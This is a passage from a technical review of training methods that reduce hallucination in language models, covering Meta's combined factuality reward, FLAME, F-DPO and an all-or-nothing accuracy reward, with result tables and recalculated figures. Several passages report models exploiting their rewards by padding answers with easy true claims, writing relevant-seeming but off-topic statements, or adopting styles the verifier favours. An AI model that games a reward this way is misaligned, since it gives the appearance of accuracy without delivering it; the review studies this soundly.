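Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fact-seeking prompts written by another model, because their attempt to pick such prompts out of real user requests gave noisy results. They began with SFT, in which the model wrote ten reasoned answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and was trained on the most precise of the ten. They then trained it online on about 4,000 other prompts. This was practical only because they sped up VeriScore by checking claims in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. Claim checking alone still used 32 high-end graphics processors.

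The baseline was the same SFT model trained with DPO. Each factuality pair consisted of the two answers to a prompt that differed most in precision, provided the gap exceeded ten points and their lengths were within 10% of each other. This gave 3,700 pairs. Without the length condition, DPO tends to learn that the shorter answer is the preferred one.

The table shows both methods on all six test sets. The FACTORY and FactBench figures come from the hardest questions in each. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o.

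| Test set | Precision: start / DPO / online | Supported claims: start / DPO / online | Win rate: DPO / online |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 / 79.7 / 79.4 | 36.8 / 32.4 / 37.2 | 47.2 / 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 / 70.5 / 70.3 | 30.7 / 26.6 / 30.8 | 33.7 / 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 / 79.2 / 79.7 | 30.7 / 33.9 / 36.9 | 32.5 / 50.4 |
| Biographies | 25.9 / 46.6 / 47.1 | 10.3 / 12.1 / 14.8 | 48.3 / 59.8 |
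| FACTORY | 22.2 / 50.9 / 54.8 | 7.8 / 16.4 / 20.2 | 30.1 / 47.1 |
| FactBench | 53.3 / 79.7 / 77.1 | 28.3 / 33.0 / 34.3 | 35.0 / 52.8 |
| Average | 45.0 / 67.8 / 68.1 | 23.5 / 25.7 / 29.0 | 37.8 / 54.4 |

Average precision rose by 23.1 points, which is the paper's claimed reduction in hallucination. The paper also reports a 23% rise in supported claims, from a starting average of 23.5. However, the starting model's six individual figures average 24.1, which would make the rise about 20%. Supported claims barely rose on LongFact and FAVA, and rose most on FACTORY, where the starting model supplied the fewest.

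DPO reached nearly the same precision but lost far more comparisons. This doesn't show that a combined reward beats FLAME, because the DPO baseline used only factuality pairs and no general prompts. That makes it closer to Tian and colleagues' method than to FLAME.

The evidence that helpfulness did not suffer is a win rate of 54.4%. GPT-4o judged the answers using AlpacaEval's instructions, but the prompts came from the six factual test sets, not the full range of AlpacaEval prompts. The result therefore covers only fact-seeking prompts, not stories, advice or code, on which the model had no further training. Longer answers probably don't explain the win rate, since the total number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40.

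Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers. They trained against a fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original. The two versions use different models, but they extract claims and search for evidence in the same way, so they could make the same mistakes.

### Which terms mattered

Chen and colleagues also trained versions with some of the terms removed. The averages cover the same six test sets.

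| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
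| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version without the relevance term shows why factuality scores can mislead. Adding the detail term to precision improved both measures, and anyone looking only at VeriScore would have chosen that model, but it had the lowest win rate in the table. When the researchers read its answers, they found general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

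The detail term was the least useful of the three. Precision alone did not make the answers less detailed than the starting model's, perhaps because the extra one in the denominator already penalized very short answers. Chen and colleagues consider a small $\lambda$ reasonable for someone who wants fuller answers, but they set it to zero in their main model. That model's gain in detail therefore came from a reward with no explicit detail term.

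The table also helps explain DPO's low win rate. Online training on precision alone won 43.5% of comparisons, about six points more than DPO, and adding the relevance bonus gained another eleven. Online training differs from DPO in other ways, but the bonus probably accounts for most of the advantage. This supports judging factual answers on relevance, whichever training method a developer uses. Lin and colleagues tried a weighted sum inside FLAME, but the final recipe kept the two kinds of pair separate.

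### Choosing and changing the weights

Chen and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum, the usual way to train for several goals at once. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the standard form. The developer multiplies each score by a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to one, and trains on the total minus a KL penalty. Changing the balance between goals requires a new training run.

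In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) let users choose the balance after training. They scored existing answers with several reward models, wrote the scores into each prompt, and used SFT to teach the model to produce the answer that had earned those scores. They then generated new answers, requesting high scores on most of the goals, and trained on the better ones. When a user supplies weights, a formula converts them into the scores to put in the prompt. With two goals weighted 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the prompt contains the highest score for the first and a score 60% of the way up the range for the second.

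Yang and colleagues tested pairs of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or human preference and faithfulness in summaries. Their method balanced the goals better than reinforcement learning on weighted sums, with about a tenth of the computing time. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the prompt instead opens with a plain sentence giving each goal's percentage, and training uses the matching weighted sum. With either method, a user could ask for high accuracy in a history of coffee and low accuracy in a story about a pig. But the user would have to choose the setting for each prompt, and many people would leave it unchanged.

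Fixed weights can also rule out a compromise that some developers would want. Suppose training can produce only three models. One scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.30 for helpfulness, another scores 0.50 and 0.70, and a third scores 0.68 and 0.48. The third is more helpful than the first and more accurate than the second, but no fixed weights give it the highest reward. Equal weights give the three models rewards of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, and any other weights favour one of the first two.

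*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing the reward during training. One version multiplies the total reward by a larger factor whenever the latest model reaches a combination of scores that no earlier model had matched. Another adjusts each goal's weight according to how much training on that goal contributes to overall improvement. The experiments used mathematics problems, with accuracy, brevity and clarity as the goals. Changing the factor raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in a GRPO run that favoured accuracy, but lowered it from 83.2% to 82.5% in a run with equal weights.

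He, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose a faster rule in *SAW*. They observed that a model masters some goals early, after which small random differences in those scores add noise to the total. They therefore weight each score by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so that goals on which answers still differ count for more. On tool-calling tasks, this raised a small model's accuracy under GRPO from 32.6% to 33.5%. It added less than 3% to training time, while Lu and colleagues' gradient method added at least 159%.

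He and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, but the effect of their rule on a yes-or-no bonus like Chen and colleagues' can be calculated. If 90% of answers earn the bonus, the ratio is 0.33. If half do, it is 1, and if only 10% do, it is 3. The weight on helpfulness would grow as the model became less helpful, as a safeguard should. The developer would still have to choose the baseline trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness, because the rule responds only to how much the scores vary.

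Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that adjusting the weights still leaves the goals competing in every update. They train one model to have a separate mode for each reward, plus one for bad behaviour of any kind, and combine the modes' next-word scores when the model answers. On science questions, this beat the best summed-reward method by 17.8 and 8.0 points on two models of 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.6 on a model twice that size. Their tests included tool use and safety but not long factual answers. If the approach works for those, a developer could change the balance between goals for each prompt without retraining.

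### Weights that depend on the prompt

A reward model can also set the balance between accuracy and helpfulness itself, based on the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduces ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives each answer 19 separate scores. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that these include honesty, verbosity and safety. A component called a gate combines the scores into one number, using weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. RewardBench measures general preferences across chat, safety and reasoning, so this result doesn't show whether the gate gives accuracy enough weight on factual questions.

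The same idea describes prompt sorting. With one score for helpfulness and one for factuality, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+w(x)\,r_{\text{fact}}(x,y)$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight that accuracy gets on prompt $x$. A yes/no prompt classifier sets $w(x)$ to a fixed value $\alpha$ when it judges the prompt fact-seeking and to zero otherwise. A gate can give any value in between. FLAME uses preference pairs instead of a summed reward, but its structure is similar, with accuracy pairs for some prompts and none for the rest. Chen and colleagues' reward has a fixed accuracy weight throughout, because every prompt they train on is fact-seeking.

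Intermediate weights help with prompts that are partly factual. Someone who asks for a bedtime story about Marie Curie's childhood in Warsaw would expect invented dialogue but would object if the story placed Warsaw in France. The classifier must either apply the full accuracy reward or ignore accuracy, while a gate could apply a fifth of the reward. A developer could approximate the gate by using an ordinary classifier's confidence as the weight, so that a prompt rated 60% likely to be fact-seeking gets $0.6\alpha$. Mistakes on borderline prompts would then affect the reward less.

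A gate still applies one weight to the whole answer, so if the claim checker counts the dialogue as false, the dialogue gets the same small penalty as the misplaced city. VeriScore reduces this problem by extracting only verifiable claims. The choice of claim checker may therefore matter as much as the precision of the weight.

A gate trained to predict people's preferences, like ArmoRM's, will give accuracy little weight if people often choose false but confident answers. A classifier with a fixed $\alpha$ avoids this risk because the developer sets the weight.

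### Correcting the labels instead of sorting the prompts

If preference data favour confident falsehoods, a developer could repair the data. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, with a method called F-DPO. In their example, a labeller prefers a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney to a plain "Canberra", so ordinary DPO would train the model to say Sydney.

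F-DPO starts from a general preference set and labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then changes the DPO loss for each pair to

$$\ell=\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l)-M\,\Delta h)}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the two answers have the same label. The margin $M$, which the researchers set to 100, is the extra gap that training must create between a factual answer and a hallucinated one. When the labels match, the formula is ordinary DPO and the original preference is unchanged.

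The margin makes factuality pairs count for more, and for longer. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier DPO example, a pair with the margin pushes the model about twice as hard as an ordinary pair at the start of training. Once the gap $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ has reached 30, it pushes about 20 times as hard, because an ordinary pair has little effect by then.

Chaduvula and colleagues began with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference collection, and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They also made more hallucinated answers by having a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct ones. After balancing, they had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with a factual answer preferred to a hallucinated one, 15,000 with two factual answers, and 10,000 with two hallucinated ones.

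They trained seven models and measured the hallucination rate, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. They tested the models on held-out prompts from the same data and on AlpacaEval's prompts.

| Model | Held-out: start / DPO / F-DPO | AlpacaEval: start / F-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% / 8.0% / 0.8% | 0.9% / 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% / 30.2% / 8.4% | 1.7% / 3.0% |
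| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% / 23.8% / 8.2% | 2.0% / 1.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 25.8% / 29.0% / 15.4% | 2.0% / 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2% / 40.0% / 30.0% | 11.0% / 9.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 7.2% / 9.2% / 6.8% | 2.3% / 1.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 9.8% / 14.2% / 11.6% | 4.4% / 4.5% |

On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more, and F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for all seven. Gemma-2 2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before training, although the paper claims consistent gains over the starting models. On AlpacaEval, hallucination rates were already low and changed little. Qwen3 8B, which improved most on the held-out prompts, hallucinated slightly more on AlpacaEval, and its average helpfulness score fell from 8.21 to 8.00 out of 10. The other six models kept or slightly improved their helpfulness scores.

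GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and marked the results, so the held-out gains partly reflect how well the models learned its standards. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and those of human annotators on a sample. A more independent check used TruthfulQA, which has questions about common misconceptions and reference answers. On this test, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. But choosing among listed answers is easier than writing a long, accurate one.

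The yes/no labels work especially poorly for long answers. The labelling instructions count any factual error, unverifiable statement or invented name as a hallucination. Each of the four coffee answers has at least one unsupported claim, so all four would get the same label. F-DPO would then learn nothing from the difference between 50% and 90% precision, and would keep the original preference for the longer answer. FLAME and Chen and colleagues' reward both use this difference in precision.

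The labels also measure more than factual accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a playful guide to handling a divorce without lawyers noticing. GPT-4o-mini gave the playful answer 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal and unethical behaviour.

F-DPO doesn't separate fact-seeking prompts from others, so it applies these labels to creative requests too. Suppose one answer to the pig prompt is a lively story with invented names, and the other is a refusal with a few true facts about the moon. A labeller would prefer the story. If GPT-4o-mini follows its instructions literally, it will mark the story as hallucinated and the refusal as factual, so F-DPO will reverse the pair and add the margin. FLAME would leave the pair unchanged. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method can conflict with creative requests, and recommend it for factual,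 safety-critical and information-seeking tasks.

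## An all-or-nothing accuracy reward with a limit on drift

FLAME's helpfulness pairs and the relevance bonus in Meta's combined reward are both meant to keep accuracy training from making the assistant less helpful. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a separate team from Meta's, argue that a developer needs neither. They attribute the damage to partial credit, which a model can earn in unhelpful ways. They use an all-or-nothing accuracy reward, a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and no helpfulness data. They still train only on fact-seeking prompts, which a language model picked out of real conversations.

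### How the reward works

The starting models are Qwen3 4B and 8B, finished reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each training prompt, the researchers ran a Google search and stored up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three reliable ones. During training the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A search step picks out eight passages from the stored pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads them alongside the whole answer and looks for contradictions. The reward is

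$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verifier finds no contradiction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and training maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The symbols are those of the DPO loss, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger pull back towards the starting model.

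The verifier's instructions count a wrong date, name, place or cause as an error, but not an omission or a statement that the passages don't mention. Factual precision is stricter about unmentioned statements, because it counts a claim as wrong unless the evidence supports it. Song and colleagues found that search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. The new reward doesn't penalize true but obscure claims, but it also doesn't penalize invented details that no stored page covers.

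An answer that admits uncertainty also earns the full point. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model graded that way scores higher by guessing.

### A biography with one false claim

The long Curie biography from earlier, with its claim about Oxford corrected, makes ten claims, and the only false one is that she died in London. The table scores this version and three others, assuming that the passages cover every claim.

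| Version | Supported claims | Factual precision | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, including the death in London | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same, plus ten easy true claims about radiation | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Place of death left out | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Profession, birthplace and birth year only | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 |

Under factual precision, the model can raise its score by padding its answer. Adding ten easy statements about radiation halves the gap to a perfect score without removing the mistake. Padding doesn't increase the all-or-nothing reward, so the model has to correct the false claim or drop it to earn the reward.

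The reward doesn't discourage short answers, though. The three-claim biography earns the full point and is the safest to write. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting the passages, a ten-claim answer passes about 60% of the time and a twenty-claim answer about 36%, although expected precision is 95% for both. An extra claim can lower the expected all-or-nothing reward but never raise it, so a model trained on this reward alone should learn to say as little as possible.

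### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty has to prevent that. In the exact solution behind DPO, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. An all-or-nothing reward gives every error-free answer the same multiplier, so the probabilities of these answers relative to one another don't change. The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives this as the theoretical reason that the model keeps its skills.

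Suppose the starting model writes the London version 70% of the time, the nine-claim version 20% and the three-claim version 10%. If $\beta$ is one third, a full point of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 20 before rescaling. The all-or-nothing reward cuts the London version to 10% and raises the other two to 60% and 30%, which keeps their two-to-one ratio. Factual precision with the same $\beta$ leaves the London version at 63%, because its score of 0.90 is close to the others' 1.00. A smaller $\beta$ would let precision remove the error too, but it would magnify every small difference between good answers, such as one caused by a single true claim that the search failed to confirm.

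The guarantee does not keep answers the same length. In the example, the three-claim biography triples its share because the longer version contained the error. On obscure subjects, where nearly every long answer contains a mistake, the error-free answers may be mostly short, and a weak penalty lets the model shift almost entirely to those. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative.

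They also tried three rewards that each change part of the recipe:

- A full point if VeriScore gave the answer at least 0.5. This remained sensitive to writing style and reduced helpfulness.
- The share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model learned to make true but less relevant statements.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier. The model learned which styles of answer the verifier liked.

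The second and third are fairly good evidence against partial credit, since they also focus on contradictions and still went wrong. The first is a loose test because a half-wrong answer can pass it.

### Results on hallucination

Two of the four hallucination tests, the biographies from Min and colleagues and WildHallucinations, call for long answers. WildHallucinations asks about real people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. For both tests, the hallucination rate is 100% minus factual precision. The other two tests call for short answers. PopQA asks about well-known and little-known subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For these, the rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong, and declining to answer does not count as wrong.

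The continuous reward in the table is online training on VeriScore, with the share of supported claims as the reward.

| Model | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Long-answer average | PopQA | GPQA | Short-answer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, start | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 57.2% |
| Continuous reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.3% |
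| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, start | 81.9% | 50.5% | 66.2% | 82.2% | 55.1% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 73.4% | 43.9% | 58.7% | 82.6% | 54.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 46.9% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 46.5% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 46.6% | 37.3% | 41.9% |

The paper gives the 8B model's starting rate on long answers as 76.2% for biographies alone and 61.9% for the average of biographies and WildHallucinations. The headline reduction of 39.3% is the relative fall in that average, from 61.9% to 37.5%. The original abstract also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but those are percentage-point drops, and the relative falls are 62% and 43%. The conference version gives 54.4%, which is the relative fall in the short-answer average.

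On biographies, the 8B model's answers shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5. Supported claims held up much better than the reward alone would lead one to expect, which supports the argument for the KL penalty.

On short questions, most of the gain came from declining to answer more often. Working back from the reported rates, the starting 8B model would get about 204 of every 1,000 PopQA questions right and 712 wrong, and decline the other 84. After training it would get about 180 right and 268 wrong, and decline 552, which is 24 fewer correct answers and 444 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

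The advantage over the continuous reward is mostly in these short answers. The 8B models differ by only three points on long answers and score the same on WildHallucinations. The 4B models differ by nine points on long answers, which is harder to dismiss.

DPO cut the 8B model's long-answer hallucination rate by only 8.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues blame the stored pairs, whose preferred answers still contain errors. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta found DPO nearly as precise as online training, so the problem may be how these particular pairs were built. A third online run, which used a general judge model's score as the reward, left the 8B model's AlpacaEval score almost unchanged and raised its long-answer hallucination rate to 65.4%. In one example, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 when the researchers corrected an answer's factual error.

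### Whether the skills survived

The evidence on skills comes from ten tests. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and IFEval measure instruction following, and IFEval uses instructions that a program can check. PopQA and GPQA appear again, this time with no option to decline. The other five cover reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
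| Qwen3 8B, start | 54.7 | 18.7 | 87.2 | 61.6 |
| Continuous reward | 42.2 | 14.9 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 53.9 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, start | 41.7 | 12.6 | 86.1 | 58.7 |
| Continuous reward | 38.4 | 11.7 | 86.0 | 57.5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 43.0 | 12.5 | 84.7 | 58.2 |

On the 8B model, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 22.8% for the continuous reward. With the all-or-nothing reward, the uncorrected win rate was also flat, at 59.4% before and 59.3% after, although the answers got shorter. The gap between the rewards was much narrower on the smaller model, where the continuous reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 8% and the all-or-nothing reward raised it by about 3%.

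For the 8B model, the average of all ten scores rose by 0.6 points, mostly because of reasoning and coding tests, while all three instruction-following scores fell slightly. IFEval fell for both model sizes, by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Changes this small could be chance, but the claim that nothing was lost depends on them.

The stopping rule weakens that claim further. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, so the tests used as evidence that the skills survived also helped decide which version of the model to report. They compared values of $\beta$ on AlpacaEval too. A model tuned against a set of tests will tend to do better on them than on tests not used for tuning. The bias is probably modest here. All-or-nothing runs typically lasted 2,000 steps, and no general score of either finished model fell by more than 5% in relative terms,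 so the rule may never have ended a run early. Still, a convincing check would use tests that played no part in training decisions.

The rule affected the continuous reward more. Its runs ended at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general skills, so it had half as much training to reduce hallucination. That makes its three-point deficit on the 8B model's long answers hard to interpret. Its AlpacaEval score still fell 22.8%, well past the 10% limit, and longer training would probably have lowered it further.

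A more basic problem with the comparison is that the continuous reward, as Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, scores the share of supported claims and has no separate bonus for relevance. In the Meta team's experiments, that bonus raised the win rate against the starting model from below parity to above it. Some of the 22.8% loss may therefore come from the missing bonus, and a developer might avoid that part by adding the bonus while keeping partial credit.

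### The two online rewards compared by another team

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared the two approaches as baselines for their own method. Their version of the continuous reward includes the detail and relevance terms, so it is closer to Meta's. They trained five models with each reward and tested them on five sets of fact-seeking questions, using VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker. They measured detail as the recall part of F1@K.

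| Model | Precision: start / continuous / all-or-nothing | Detail: start / continuous / all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

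The two rewards perform almost equally. Averaged over the five models, precision is 59.6% with the continuous reward and 59.7% with the all-or-nothing one, and detail is 77.3% and 77.2%, respectively. With the relevance and detail terms included, partial credit did not noticeably lower either measure, though the comparison doesn't include AlpacaEval scores for either reward.

More surprisingly, neither reward improved accuracy much over the starting models' average of 59.5%. The gains are in detail and come almost entirely from the two Llama models. More detail is an odd result for the all-or-nothing reward, which gives no credit for extra claims. Llama models don't reason before answering by default, so Luo and colleagues first trained them to do so, and that step may account for part of the change.

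The newer comparison conflicts most sharply with the original results for Qwen3 8B on biographies. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that hallucination fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, so precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the newer comparison, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two teams used different checkers, which could explain the different starting points but probably not why precision rose 30 points in one case and not at all in the other.

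Training settings are a more likely cause. Luo and colleagues give the formulas for both rewards but not the values of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ or the number of training steps. If $\beta$ was too large or the run too short, the Qwen models would stay close to where they started, much as the table shows. Luo and colleagues also had less reason to tune the baselines than their own method, which trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable steps. That method raised Qwen3 8B's precision on biographies to 45.6%, so the test could detect a large improvement.

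## What sorting the prompts adds in the original experiments

Both online methods train only on fact-seeking prompts, so neither team measured the effect of applying accuracy training to every prompt. Lin and colleagues measured this in the 2024 experiments behind FLAME. They trained Llama-2 70B in about a dozen ways, two of them without the prompt classifier. Comparing those two runs with the others shows what sorting adds beyond the other parts of the method.

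### The main comparison

The researchers measured helpfulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and accuracy by factual precision (FActScore) on three sets of fact-seeking prompts. These were requests for biographies of 183 people, 241 of the AlpacaEval prompts, and 141 prompts from FAVA, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the errors.

FLAME's own classifier selected the 241 AlpacaEval prompts for this test. If it misses some kind of fact-seeking prompt, that kind is absent from both the factuality training and the test, so the scores would not reflect the mistake.

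In the table, "ordinary SFT" means training on human answers to every prompt. "Sorted SFT" uses the model's own answers for fact-seeking prompts and human answers for the rest. All win rates are against the model in the third row, which therefore scores 50.0.

| Llama-2 70B model | Win rate | Biographies | AlpacaEval, fact-seeking | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat release | 66.2 | 33.2 | 39.3 | 47.5 |
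| Ordinary SFT | 27.1 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 50.0 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary SFT, then factuality pairs | 40.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary SFT, then both kinds | 51.7 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Sorted SFT | 29.1 | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Sorted SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 50.4 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| Sorted SFT, then both kinds (full FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

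Compared with standard training (third row), the full recipe raised precision by 5.6 points on biographies, 7.1 on the AlpacaEval prompts and 6.0 on FAVA. Most of the gain came from fewer false claims, which fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, from 34.6 to 25.5 per AlpacaEval answer and from 26.8 to 22.2 per FAVA answer. Correct claims rose by about one per answer on each set, so the model was not simply making fewer claims.

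The FLAME model said less about obscure people. Lin and colleagues print biographies of Marianne McAndrew, an actress in the film *Hello, Dolly!*. The standard model wrote ten numbered points, including two named husbands with wedding dates. The FLAME model wrote one paragraph, which says about her marriages only that she married twice. Neither got the year of the film right (it came out in 1969). For a well-known actor, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

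Training on factuality pairs alone gave about the same accuracy as the full recipe, but the resulting model won only 40.8% of comparisons. That low win rate may partly reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that DPO on accuracy-ranked pairs tends to make a model's answers shorter, and this model's AlpacaEval answers were about a fifth shorter than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues showed that the judge favours long answers, and the FLAME paper mentions no correction for length.

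Meta's chat model won about two in three comparisons with the baseline, but it had the lowest precision on biographies and FAVA, with 43.6 false claims per biography. FLAME only matched the baseline's helpfulness, so the experiments don't show whether its training recipe would reduce helpfulness in a model that starts out as helpful as Meta's.

The paper gives one result per recipe, with no repeated runs and no error bars. In the checklist published with it, Lin and colleagues say that win-rate comparisons are not suited to significance tests. It is still possible to put a limit on the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Each prompt contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of such numbers cannot exceed 0.5. The standard error of a win rate is therefore at most

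$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{805}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. FLAME's 51.2% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 48% to 55%. The four models that trained on helpfulness pairs, with win rates between 50.0% and 51.7%, are indistinguishable on this measure. Training the same recipe again would add further variation, which nobody can estimate from a single run.

### What each training stage contributes

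Those four models combine ordinary or sorted SFT with DPO that includes or omits factuality pairs, so comparing them separates the effects of the two stages. Each range below covers the effect of changing one stage under both settings of the other.

| Test set | Gain from sorted SFT | Gain from adding factuality pairs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.6 to 2.6 | 5.6 |
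| AlpacaEval, fact-seeking | 2.3 to 3.7 | 3.4 to 4.8 | 7.1 |
| FAVA | 2.1 to 2.5 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

The SFT stage matters more for biographies, and the factuality pairs matter more for the other two sets, possibly because many of the 183 people are obscure. Self-written answers should help most on topics the model has learned least about.

Adding factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs had different effects depending on the SFT stage. After ordinary SFT, it cut false claims per biography from 35.0 to 30.3 and reduced correct claims by about one. After sorted SFT, false claims barely changed (28.7 to 28.5), while correct claims rose from 24.0 to 25.9. Sorted SFT had already removed most of the false claims that the pairs would otherwise have removed.

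On biographies, the finished model has lower precision than the sorted SFT model it started from (47.9% against 49.5%). DPO on helpfulness pairs alone lowered precision after both ordinary and sorted SFT. Adding factuality pairs recovered the whole loss after ordinary SFT (from 44.7% to 42.3%, then up to 44.9%) but only half of it after sorted SFT (from 49.5% to 46.3%, then up to 47.9%). On the other two sets, DPO with both kinds of pair raised precision by 7.3 and 4.7 points over the sorted SFT model.

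These experiments don't isolate the effect of the classifier. Sorted SFT differs from ordinary SFT in using the model's own answers and in using them only on some prompts. The factuality pairs add a new accuracy score as well as a restriction to fact-seeking prompts. A developer might get the same gains from the new data without sorting the prompts.

### Supervised fine-tuning without the classifier

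To test this for SFT, Lin and colleagues gave every prompt both its human answer and ten answers from the pretrained model. Each time a prompt came up in training, they used a human or a model answer with equal probability, whether the prompt asked for the pig story or the history of coffee.

The win rates in this table are measured against the ordinary SFT model, which is much weaker than the baseline above. That is why sorted SFT scores 51.2 here but 29.1 in the earlier table. The match with full FLAME's 51.2 is a coincidence.

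| SFT answers | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, for every prompt | 50.0 | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| The model's own, for every prompt | 48.1 | 48.5 | 19.6 / 20.6 |
| Either source at random, no sorting | 47.6 | 48.4 | 20.5 / 21.4 |
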